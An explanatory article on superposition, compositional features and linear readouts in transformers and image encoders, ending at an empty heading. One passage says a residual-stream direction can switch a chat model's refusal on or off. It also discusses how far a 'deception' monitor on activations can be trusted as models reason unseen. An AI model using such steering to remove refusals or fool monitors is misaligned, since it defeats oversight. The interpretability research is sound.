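# Superposition and compositional features in a transformer's residual stream

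## Features, directions and the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, have found that many directions in this vector space correspond to properties a person can name, such as the sentiment of a sentence. A model seems to represent far more of these properties than its vectors have entries. Researchers usually call the arrangement that would make this possible *superposition*. *Composition* means describing one input by several properties that can occur in many combinations, as when a text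 is in French, polite and about cooking.

### The running sum

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard description of a transformer's working state. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The *residual stream* at a position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, a linear map turns this sum into scores for the next token. An *activation* is the value of the stream at a given point, on a given input.

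A layer reads from the residual stream by taking dot products. For each one, it multiplies each entry of the stream by the matching entry of a fixed weight vector and adds up the products. The layer writes by adding a vector to the stream, which does no computation itself.

A stream with two entries is enough to show both writing and reading. Suppose it starts at (0, 0). One layer detects that the text is in French and adds 2 × (1, 0). A later layer detects that the text is a question and adds 1 × (0, 1), so the stream now holds (2, 1). Any layer after that can read the French feature by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the question feature by taking the dot product with (0, 1), which gives 1. Each result is the amount originally written, unaffected by the other feature.

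Real transformers also rescale the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a varying overall scale. They also note that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. They saw hints that some parts of the network do this by writing the negative of what they read.

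The number of entries in the stream is its width, or dimension, *d*. A table of 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives typical values. *d* is 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, and 8,192 for the largest Llama and Qwen models in the table, which have 70 billion parameters or slightly more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models of 20 and 120 billion parameters both have *d* = 2,880, so width doesn't depend on size alone.

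Some recent models keep more than one running sum. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, widened the residual stream of its V4 models from *d* numbers to several parallel streams of *d* numbers each. If X stands for the parallel streams stacked as rows, the update at each layer is

X_new = B X + C F(A X).

Here A blends the streams into one *d*-dimensional input, F is the layer's computation, C distributes the output over the streams, and B carries the old contents forward with some mixing between streams. A, B and C all depend partly on the input. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the smaller V4 model, which has 43 layers and four streams of 4,096 dimensions. A typical attention or MLP layer effectively used about two of the four streams, and in the second half of the network the streams were carried forward with almost no mixing. Layers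 in such a model still read a blend and write by addition, but the residual stream consists of four vectors with different contents.

Even a wide residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons (individual computing units) that communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and the same number after it.

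An engineer could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, and apply a matching rotation to every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual entry, such as number 17, to mean anything by itself, so interpretability researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### Features and the directions that carry them

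A *feature* is a property of the input or of the model's state, such as "is in French" or "is a question", whose value the activation encodes. Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would make an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as either. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude chemical structure that a protein-folding network may rely on but no chemist has described yet. They preferred the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

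A *linear representation* is an activation built as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. With *m* features, the activation x is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its *representation vector*, the direction it adds. The property itself may be a very complicated function of the text. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

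Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the term *linear accessibility* for the case where every feature has a *probe vector* bᵢ whose dot product with x gives zᵢ, up to a small error. This is useful to a network because a layer begins with dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. Earlier work often treated linear accessibility and linear representation as one property, but Garg and colleagues show that they are distinct and that accessibility is more demanding.

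The claim that networks store features in this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formulation of it. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a direction encodes how strongly a property is present, but the paper's results suggest that some directions instead encode a coordinate, meaning a position on a scale.

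Two directions are *orthogonal* when their dot product is zero, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the layer that detects questions writes along (0.6, 0.8) instead. The stream then holds (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Reading the French feature along its own direction gives 2.6, but its true value is 2. The extra 0.6 is *interference*, the part of a feature's reading that comes from other active features. Reading the question feature along its own direction gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, more than double its true value of 1.

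With only two features, the probe vector (1, −0.75) solves this problem. It is orthogonal to the question direction, and its dot product with the stream is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value. Garg and colleagues give the same kind of example with "cat" and "happy". For a clean reading, each probe vector must be orthogonal, or nearly so, to the representation vectors of the *other* features, but the representation vectors may overlap with one another.

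The remedy fails once a third feature has its own direction in the same plane. A probe for French would have to be orthogonal to two different directions, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. This is an example of superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions (*m* > *d*), so their directions cannot all be orthogonal and some interference is unavoidable.

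High-dimensional spaces have far more room for nearly orthogonal directions than a plane does. A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, but for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. Directions chosen at random are usually nearly orthogonal. If every entry of two vectors is set to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d* by coin flip, their dot product is typically about 1/√*d* in size. At *d* = 4,096 that is about 0.016, compared with 1 for the dot product of a vector with itself.

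Small overlaps still add up, so the number of features active at once, written *k*, matters. *Sparsity* means that *k* is small, with only a few of the possible features active on any one input. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are active with value 1, each reads as 1.31, an error that a network may be able to tolerate. If all five are active with value 1, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, as if no feature were present.

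*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the regime in which superposition is useful into one line. In the letters used here it reads

*k* ≪ *d* ≪ *m* ≪ number of patterns of active features,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The last step is where composition comes in, since a few thousand features taken a handful at a time yield an enormous number of descriptions. It is also a source of strain, because, as Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues, composition and superposition compete for the same space.

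### Probes, dictionaries and steering

Researchers who study a trained model have its activations but no list of its features. A *linear probe* is a direction they fit to labelled examples so that its dot product with an activation predicts a chosen property. Levine illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A probe for grammatical number takes the activation at the last word and returns a value above some threshold if the subject is plural.

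*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activation to change what the model does. In Levine's example, a vector steers towards the plural if adding it makes "are" more likely relative to "is". The probe and the steering vector come from different experiments and need not point the same way, though sometimes one direction serves for both. Levine cites work on several open chat models in which a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction switches refusal on or off.

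Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, the *dictionary*. It uses one set of weights to measure how strongly each dictionary entry is present and another to rebuild the activation, and the two sets often differ. According to Garg and colleagues, this has caused confusion over which set holds the "true" features. They see no need to choose, because a feature has both a probe vector and a representation vector.

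### Three questions in one

Asking whether a network can represent compositional features can mean any of three questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

One question is whether attributes can be added in any combination and each still be read afterwards. If "French", "polite" and "about cooking" each have a direction, the activation for a polite French recipe should be close to the sum of the three directions, even if the training data held few such recipes. Because of interference, a code may work for three attributes at a time but fail for thirty.

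Another problem is *binding*, which means recording which attribute belongs to which object. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector records only that both animals are present, so a capybara perched on a duck gives the same sum. To distinguish the two scenes, a network must do something more, such as transforming one of the vectors before adding it or spreading the information over several token positions.

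The remaining question is whether an observer who has only the activations can recover the parts. The network's later layers may use a feature that is hard for an observer to identify. A probe can also succeed when the network has no corresponding feature. Olah describes a network with a separate neuron for every pair of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would work there by adding up all the neurons for red things, even though the network has no feature for red as such. Levine raises a similar doubt about sparse autoencoders. The dictionary may consist of features the network uses, or it may only be a new coordinate system that makes the activations easier to describe.

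Binding can make features harder to recover. If the network marks an object's role by transforming its vectors, a single concept has one direction before the transformation and another after it, and a dictionary will probably list the two as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. They also describe the opposite risk, that some ways of combining vectors hide important features altogether.

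### Reading a concept or a motive off an activation

These distinctions matter in practice because people want to use activations as evidence about what a model is doing. Levine observes that current safety practice relies heavily on the reasoning a model writes out, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Activations are the obvious other source of evidence, and researchers already name directions after traits and motives.

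Suppose a monitor takes the dot product of an activation with a direction labelled "deception" and gets a high number. Interference from other active features could account for some of it. The model could also be representing someone else's deception, such as that of a character in a story the user has asked for. Or the direction could track something that merely accompanied deception in the examples used to fit it. The number supports a claim about the model's own motive only if none of these is the case, and even then the motive may not affect the output.

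Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical case of that last kind. A layer adds to each position a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, so toxic content has two directions in the stream, one for the current token and one for the previous token. If the last word of each prompt is usually harmless, a probe fitted only at that word may learn the previous-token direction and predict toxic continuations well. Subtracting that direction could still do little to stop them if the model relies mainly on the current-token direction. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible mechanism, not an observation, but they cite several reports of real systems in which the best direction for prediction differed from the best one for control.

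A more direct test is an intervention such as *activation patching*, in which the researcher overwrites an activation's component along one direction with its value on a different input and measures whether the behaviour changes. If it does not, the direction may still predict the behaviour, but the experiment gives no reason to think the model uses it.

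## Coloured shapes in a handful of neurons

Olah bases his claim that composition and superposition compete for space on a small example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how neurons might encode objects. There are 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Let the colours be red, green, black and white, and the shapes circle, square, triangle and star. Every neuron is either on (1) or off (0). Thorpe set out four codes for these objects, ranging from "local" to "highly distributed".

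The codes differ in which groups of objects a single later neuron can select. The neuron takes the dot product of its weights with an object's code and fires if the total passes a threshold, so it can select a group such as all the red objects. Sixteen objects form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible groups.

### One neuron per object

In Thorpe's local code, each of the 16 objects has its own neuron. A later neuron can select any group of objects by giving a weight of 1 to those in the group and 0 to the rest. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

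The code generalises poorly to new combinations. Suppose a network has been trained on every object except the white star. The white-star neuron has never been active, so training has not adjusted its outgoing weights, and nothing the network has learned about white things or about stars carries over.

In Olah's example, a probe for "red" succeeds on this local code even though the code has no "red" feature. This success means little, partly because a probe could select so many other groups just as well, including ones with nothing in common, such as the red circle, the green star and the black square. It shows only that the network tells the 16 objects apart, which was already clear. A better test is to fit the probe without any red stars and then try it on one. The probe fails this test on the local code because it has no basis for giving the red-star neuron any weight.

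### One neuron per attribute

Thorpe's "semi-local" code has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square turns on the "red" and "square" neurons. A white star that the network has never seen turns on two neurons that the network has used many times, and a later neuron responds using the weights it has already learned for each. A probe for "red" fitted without red stars can detect red in them, because the same neuron is on for every red object.

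This reduces flexibility, because no single later neuron can select black circles and white triangles while leaving out black triangles and white circles. The weights for black + circle and white + triangle would each have to add up to more than the threshold, while those for black + triangle and white + circle would each have to add up to the threshold or less. These conditions can't all hold, because each pair of objects uses the same four weights once, so both pairs have the same combined total.

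A rule of this form is an *exclusive or* (XOR). It holds when exactly one of two properties, here "black" and "triangle", is present. A network can get around the problem by computing the XOR separately and storing it as another feature, but it cannot do this for every rule. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the number of XORs grows exponentially with the number of features once each XOR can involve more than two features. The post also considers the counterargument that a model may represent some XORs as a by-product of other useful computation, in which case they would not take up extra capacity.

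### Four neurons for sixteen objects

Four two-valued neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states, enough for each object to have its own. Olah calls this dense code "maximal superposition". Each combination of colour and shape is again treated as one indivisible feature, and the four neurons store 16 such features.

If states are assigned to objects arbitrarily, a later neuron usually cannot select a colour. Suppose 0000 and 1111 stand for red objects, and 0011 and 1100 for white ones. For any choice of weights, the weighted inputs from the two red states add up to the same number as those from the two white states, so no threshold can separate red from white. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four states for the red objects, only 88 would let a single neuron select them. A new object gets whatever state is left over, regardless of its colour or shape. The code also cannot represent anything in between its items,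 such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners.

A more orderly assignment does better. If the first two neurons encode the colour (00, 01, 10 or 11) and the last two encode the shape, a later neuron can select any single colour or shape, and a white star gets a sensible code even if it is new. That neuron still cannot select "red or white" if these are 00 and 11. The dense code therefore does poorly partly because the assignment is arbitrary and partly because there are few neurons. The orderly version works because an object never has two colours, so the colours can share the same two neurons.

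### The mixed code

Thorpe's remaining code, the "semi-distributed" one, also uses this kind of room. It represents colour and shape with separate neurons, but the colours share neurons with one another, and so do the shapes. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

Six neurons are enough for a code of this kind. Green activates neurons A and B, red activates A and C, black activates B and C, and white activates all three. Neurons D, E and F encode the four shapes in the same way. A later neuron detects green by computing A + B − C, which is 2 for green, 1 for white, and 0 for red and black. Its weights (1, 1, −1) differ from the pattern (1, 1, 0) that green adds, just as a probe vector may differ from a representation vector.

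These six neurons support the same selections as the eight of the semi-local code but, unlike those eight, cannot represent two colours at once. Turning on the neurons for red and for green gives A, B and C, which is the code for white.

| Code | Neurons | Groups a single later neuron can select, out of 65,536 | State for an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per object | 16 | 65,536 | A neuron that has never been on |
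| One neuron per attribute | 8 | 6,902 | Two familiar neurons |
| Mixed, as built here | 6 | 6,902 | Two familiar patterns |
| Dense | 4 | 1,882 | Depends on the assignment |

The dense code supports 1,882 groups under every assignment. The assignment only decides whether useful groups, such as the red objects, are among them.

### Two ideas in the word "distributed"

In Hinton's (1986) classic definition of a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many computing elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Both the eight-neuron code and the dense code broadly fit this definition, although they behave very differently. Olah proposes asking separately whether a code uses composition and whether it uses superposition, instead of ranking codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Elhage and colleagues had already separated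 these two ideas in their paper on toy models, using the same 16 objects.

The older labels also depend on what counts as an item. *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004) describes a network with one neuron per letter. Its code looks local when it is shown one letter, because one neuron is active, but the same network's code looks distributed when it is shown two letters, because two neurons are active. Similarly, the eight-neuron code is local for colours and distributed for coloured shapes.

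Writers still disagree about whether superposition is a kind of distributed representation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic paper on extracting features from a large language model, calls it a subtype. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a possible counterexample, in which a model has 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The neurons would represent 200 features, which is superposition, but each feature would be represented by a single neuron, so the representation is not distributed. The model could tell which of a neuron's two features is present because the rest of its state already records whether the text is code or fiction.

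### Counting states

The two strategies conflict because a group of *d* two-valued neurons has only 2^*d* states. If *m* two-valued features can occur in any combination, each of the 2^*m* combinations needs its own state, so *m* can be at most *d*. If the features never occur together, each needs only one state, and the neurons can hold up to 2^*d* of them. Twenty neurons can store either 20 features that combine freely or 1,048,576 that appear one at a time. Olah adds that a network needs a non-linear step to retrieve features packed this densely.

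Most real cases lie between one feature at a time and any combination of features. A description of a text may use many features, but far from all of them. Suppose there are a million possible features and exactly 100 are active at once. The number of ways to choose those 100 has a base-2 logarithm of about 1,470, so in principle 1,470 two-valued neurons have enough states for every such combination. Allowing any number of the features to be active would take a million neurons, and allowing only one at a time would take 20.

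In general, the number of bits needed for *k* active features out of *m* is roughly

*k* log₂(*m*/*k*) + 1.44*k*.

The number of active features matters much more than the number of possible ones. Doubling the list to two million features while still using 100 at a time adds about 100 bits. Doubling the active features to 200 raises the total to about 2,740 bits. Olah describes the effect in terms of "holes". When many combinations rarely or never occur, their states can store something else. In the coloured shapes example, eight attributes would have 256 combinations if they combined freely, but objects with one colour and one shape use only 16 of them.

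How much a network gains from extra features depends on whether adding them makes more features active at once. If it doesn't, the number of bits needed grows very slowly. But if every feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, say one in 10,000, then doubling the number of features also doubles the number active at once, and the number of bits doubles too. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about a related bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. At a fixed level of sparsity, the bound on the number of features grows only in proportion to *d*, though sparser features allow a larger multiple of *d*.

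### What the count leaves out

Storing the active features takes at least 1,470 bits, if any decoding method is allowed. A network could come close to this minimum by storing them as a list of 100 numbers of 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits in all. But checking whether a particular feature is active would then mean comparing its number with every entry in the list, which a single dot product cannot do. The minimum therefore rules out some codes, but it does not show that the next layer could use the codes it permits.

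Ease of reading may matter less where a network only has to pass information along. Elhage and colleagues mention a hypothesis from neuroscience that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to send over a limited number of nerve fibres. Their toy networks did useful computation on features in moderate superposition, so a network may not always need to decompress features fully before computing with them.

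The count also leaves out noise. It treats every state as available for storage, but any protection against noise requires leaving some states unused. In the dense code, every state stands for some object, so a single neuron in the wrong state turns one object into another with no sign of an error. In the eight-neuron code, the same error leaves the object with no colour or two colours, or with no shape or two shapes, which a later layer could detect. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) similarly argues that local codes in brains allow very efficient detection of features in noisy data, and that distributed codes are more versatile but need more neurons to match that efficiency.

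Olah warns that the note may contain mistakes, asks readers to treat it like a blog post and does not claim that the distinction is new. The counting step is sound for two-valued neurons, but it is less obvious how much of it applies to a transformer, whose activations are real numbers.

### From on/off neurons to real numbers

A real number can take infinitely many values, so counting states sets a limit only if precision is finite. A residual stream with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits, which is far too few for a million freely combining features but far more than the 1,470 bits needed if only 100 are active at a time. The way layers read features sets a stricter limit. If each feature must be readable with one dot product and a threshold, *m* freely combining features need at least *m* dimensions, however precise the numbers are.

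With real values, a code can also look distributed merely because it has been rotated. Rotating the eight-neuron code, like rotating the residual stream, can make all eight neurons help represent every object. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear reader can do exactly as much with the rotated code as with the original, because the feature directions are still orthogonal. The rotated code therefore involves no superposition, however many neurons respond to each object.

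Storing more features still conflicts with combining them freely. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), and a mixed colour is the sum of the three, each scaled by its amount. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) is at the point (1/3, 0). So is a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because it is the dark red plus 2/3 of each colour, and equal amounts of the three colours cancel. If at most two of the three may be active, every point represents exactly one colour, but this excludes salmon and white, which contain all three.

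## Image encoders tested on unseen combinations

Thorpe designed his codes by hand, whereas a trained network learns its code. *Necessary Conditions for Compositional Generalization of Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines what the code in an image encoder must look like if the network handles new combinations reliably. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a single vector, called its *embedding*. A researcher keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear *readout* on its embeddings for each attribute, such as colour. The readout scores each possible value of the attribute by taking the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector for that value and adding a constant offset, then picks the value with the highest score.

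Let *p* be the number of attributes and *v* the number of values each can take, so there are *v*^*p* combinations. The coloured shapes have *p* = 2 and *v* = 4.

### Three requirements

Two true-or-false attributes of a photograph, "contains a cat" and "contains a person", give four possible combinations. In a photograph of a cat lying on a person, both are true. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh set three requirements for handling such combinations.

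*Divisibility* means that the embedding space has a separate region for each combination, so that some pair of linear readouts gets both attributes right in all four kinds of photograph. *Transferability* means that readouts trained on some of the combinations also classify the others correctly. If the training photographs show empty rooms, cats alone and people alone, the readouts should still detect both a cat and a person in a photograph of a cat lying on a person.

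*Stability* means that training on a different selection of combinations leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. If a readout trained on one selection assigns a 95% probability to "cat" for the image of the cat on the person, and a readout trained on another assigns 55%, both correctly detect the cat, but the encoder fails the stability requirement. None of the three requirements covers binding, which here concerns who is lying on whom.

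### Why the parts must add up and be orthogonal

For two-valued attributes, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove that these requirements force a particular geometry on the embeddings. They assume that the readouts are linear and that gradient descent trains them on cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Every embedding must then be a sum of parts,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_p,

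where each part depends only on the value of its own attribute. Flipping an attribute changes the embedding by a fixed *difference vector*, and the difference vectors of different attributes must be orthogonal.

The theorem covers two kinds of training selection. One is any selection of 2^(*p*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of them. The other has only *p* + 1 combinations, a central one and the *p* others that differ from it in a single attribute. For photographs that may contain a cat, a person, both or neither, each selection includes three of the four combinations.

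A small example shows why adding up is not enough. Suppose a cat adds (1, 0) to the embedding and a person adds (0.6, 0.8), the same overlapping directions as in the earlier example of French and questions. An empty room is at (0, 0), and a cat on a person is at (1.6, 0.8). Training the cat readout on the empty room, the cat alone and the person alone gives the weights (2, −1.5) and the offset −1. The cat on the person then scores 3.2 − 1.2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the readout correctly detects the cat.

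If the training set contains the cat on the person instead of the person alone, gradient descent finds the weights (2, 0) and the offset −1. A person alone then scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the readout reports a cat that isn't there. A readout that works for all four photographs exists, but training finds it from only one of the two training sets. If a person adds (0, 1) instead, both training sets lead to the weights (2, 0) and the offset −1, which are correct for all four photographs. Learning the readout reliably therefore requires orthogonality, even though the attributes can be read whenever a suitable readout exists.

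The proof starts from the known result that gradient descent on cross-entropy leads towards the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates two classes of examples with the widest margin, if any hyperplane can separate them. If each class is extended to include all weighted averages of its examples, this hyperplane bisects the shortest line between the two classes at a right angle. The proof scales the readout so that the nearest examples on either side score +1 and −1.

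In a selection of *p* + 1 combinations, only one example differs from the rest in whether it contains a cat. That example must be the nearest of its class, so it scores exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is this single example in some selection, and stability requires the readout to be the same for all selections. Every combination's cat score is therefore exactly +1 or −1, whatever its other attributes.

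The shortest line from the odd one out might end at a weighted average of several other examples. To rule this out, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh compare two selections whose central combinations differ only in the cat. Both selections lead to the same readout, so their shortest lines have the same length and direction. For any other attribute, this requires two weights in the averages to add up to zero. Weights can't be negative, so both are zero, and the line must join two combinations that differ only in the cat. Adding a cat therefore moves the embedding by the same vector in every photograph, so the embedding is a sum of vectors for its parts.

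Adding a person does not change the cat score, so the person's difference vector has a dot product of zero with the cat readout's weights. Those weights point along the cat's difference vector, so the two difference vectors are orthogonal.

The converse also holds for two-valued attributes. If the parts sum to the embedding and their difference vectors are orthogonal, either kind of selection produces readouts that are correct for every combination. With more than two values per attribute, the paper shows only that someone who can recover the parts can construct suitable readouts, which gradient descent may not find.

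### At most *d* attributes

A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* orthogonal difference vectors, so an encoder that meets all three requirements can have at most *d* two-valued attributes. Letting the vectors overlap does not raise this limit. Counting regions shows, from divisibility alone, that features that combine freely need at least one dimension each.

The readout for a two-valued attribute divides the embedding space along a hyperplane, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. With *p* attributes there are *p* hyperplanes, and each of the 2^*p* combinations needs a region of its own. Let R(*p*, *d*) be the largest number of regions that *p* hyperplanes can cut out of *d* dimensions. The last hyperplane to be added is itself a space of *d* − 1 dimensions, which the other *p* − 1 hyperplanes cut into at most R(*p* − 1, *d* − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing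 region in two, so

R(*p*, *d*) = R(*p* − 1, *d*) + R(*p* − 1, *d* − 1).

Starting from a single undivided region, this gives

R(*p*, *d*) = C(*p*, 0) + C(*p*, 1) + … + C(*p*, *d*),

where C(*p*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *p*.

Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight combinations of three attributes. The sum reaches 2^*p* only when *d* is at least *p*. With *p* = 10 and *d* = 5, the sum is 638, so at least 386 of the 1,024 combinations have no region. The loss is small when *d* is just below *p* (nine dimensions leave out only one of the 1,024), but with 10,000 attributes in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one combination in 10⁷⁰ has a region.

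The limit stays at *d* ≥ *p* however many values each attribute has. For any two values of an attribute, the difference between their scores again defines a hyperplane, so the same count applies. The limit can also be reached. If the four colours are at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one axis, the readout for colour *j* can give position *c* the score 2*jc* − *j*². An object of colour 2 then gets the scores 3, 4, 3 and 0, so colour 2 correctly gets the highest score. With the shapes along a second axis, all 16 objects fit in two dimensions.

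A stricter limit applies if the scores (also called logits) may take only two values, one when the attribute value is present and another when it is absent. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh show that, without offsets, this takes

*d* ≥ 1 + *p*(*v* − 1).

For each attribute, one value is present and the other *v* − 1 are absent, so its *v* scores always have the same total. Any one score can be calculated from the others and that total. Assuming the total is not zero, this leaves *v* − 1 independent scores per attribute, plus one for the total that all attributes share. The coloured shapes then need seven dimensions instead of two. The weaker bound applies when the right value only has to score highest, and the stricter one when every score has to equal a fixed "on" or "off" value.

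The training objective also affects how close a system comes to the limit. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained embeddings directly, without an encoder, for up to ten attributes with between 2 and 96 values each, to find the smallest *d* that gave 99% accuracy per attribute. When the readout chose the highest-scoring value of each attribute, about *p* dimensions were enough. When each value had its own yes-or-no readout, the embeddings often needed about 2*p*, because a single threshold can pick out any point on a circle, which takes two dimensions, but only the end points of a line.

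### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh then measured how closely existing encoders match this geometry. They tested 28 versions of several model families, with embeddings of 384 to 1,280 dimensions. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The three main datasets contain every combination of their attribute values.

| Dataset | Attributes (number of values) | Images | *p* | Dimensions needed for two-valued scores |
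|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | Character (68), background (64), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 | 4 | 135 |
| dSprites | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 | 6 | 44 |
| MPI3D | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 64,800 | 7 | 34 |

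Even the stricter limit is well below the size of the smallest embedding. The tests can therefore show whether trained encoders have additive and orthogonal parts, but not what happens when there are too many attributes to fit.

To test whether the parts add up to an image's embedding, they calculated each attribute value's part by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value and subtracting the overall mean. Adding an image's parts to the overall mean gives its predicted embedding. R² measures how well the predictions fit, and is 1 if they are exact and 0 if they are no better than using the overall mean for every image.

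The R² calculation included only the directions that the trained readouts use, and the data was first rescaled to vary equally along each of them. Without this rescaling, a few dominant directions can hide a poor fit. In one constructed example, the embeddings carried no information about one of their two attributes but still had an R² of 0.991. Rescaling lowered it to 0.564.

The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. Every encoder beat the baseline on every dataset. Even the constructed example reached 0.564 after rescaling, so a score of 0.5 is weak evidence by itself, and the gap to the baseline is more useful. These scores show only a partial match, although the paper's conference abstract uses the phrase "strong evidence for linear factorization". The part of the embeddings that the sums left unexplained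 was spread over many directions, with no dominant pattern.

The results for orthogonality are clearer. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh compared the directions of the parts using the absolute cosine, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for parallel ones. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between different attributes in the pretrained encoders, compared with 0.32 in an untrained one. It averaged about 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same attribute, where the theorem does not require orthogonality. Training seems to separate the attributes, but not completely, since independent random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.

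The values of ordered attributes also occupied few dimensions. The six sizes in dSprites lay almost along a single line, and the orientations formed a smooth curve in two dimensions. Attributes without a natural order, such as the animal characters, needed more dimensions.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained the readouts on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on held-out ones. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the untrained encoder did worst on both measures. The pattern persisted when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect.

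They also replaced the trained readouts with vectors that the models' text encoders produce for phrases such as "A picture of a small object", and tested these on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images labelled with an adjective and a noun. Both datasets appeared after the CLIP models and contain many unusual combinations, so the encoders are unlikely to have seen these combinations in training. R² and accuracy again rose together.

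A correlation across encoders does not show that additive structure causes the better accuracy, because better training could improve both. *Beyond Decodability* (2025) found that in models trained from scratch, linear readouts often worked well even when the representations were not additive, and that additive structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, had also found that pretrained DINO and CLIP models performed above chance but imperfectly.

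### How far the theorem reaches

Stability is a demanding assumption because it requires exactly the same probabilities from every admissible selection, including the least helpful ones. A developer who trains a readout once, on varied data, needs much less. Without stability, readouts can classify every combination correctly even when the embeddings are not sums of their parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh construct examples with an R² as low as 0.32. In some of these, many embeddings lie very close to a decision boundary, so a small change to the image could alter the answer. The theorem therefore describes an ideal of robust generalisation, and a model that falls short of it can still be right most of the time.

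The theorem also treats the encoder as fixed. It compares readouts trained on different selections, so "unseen" means unseen by the readout. It does not predict how an encoder will embed a combination missing from its own training data. The encoder must already embed the image of the cat on the person as the sum of its parts.

The experiments cover only the single vector that a vision model's encoder produces for each image. Later layers of a transformer can process the residual stream non-linearly, so a fixed linear readout is a less natural model of how the network uses it. Other experiments have looked for orthogonal subspaces in transformers trained on sequences with known independent parts.

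### Why sparse combinations escape the limit

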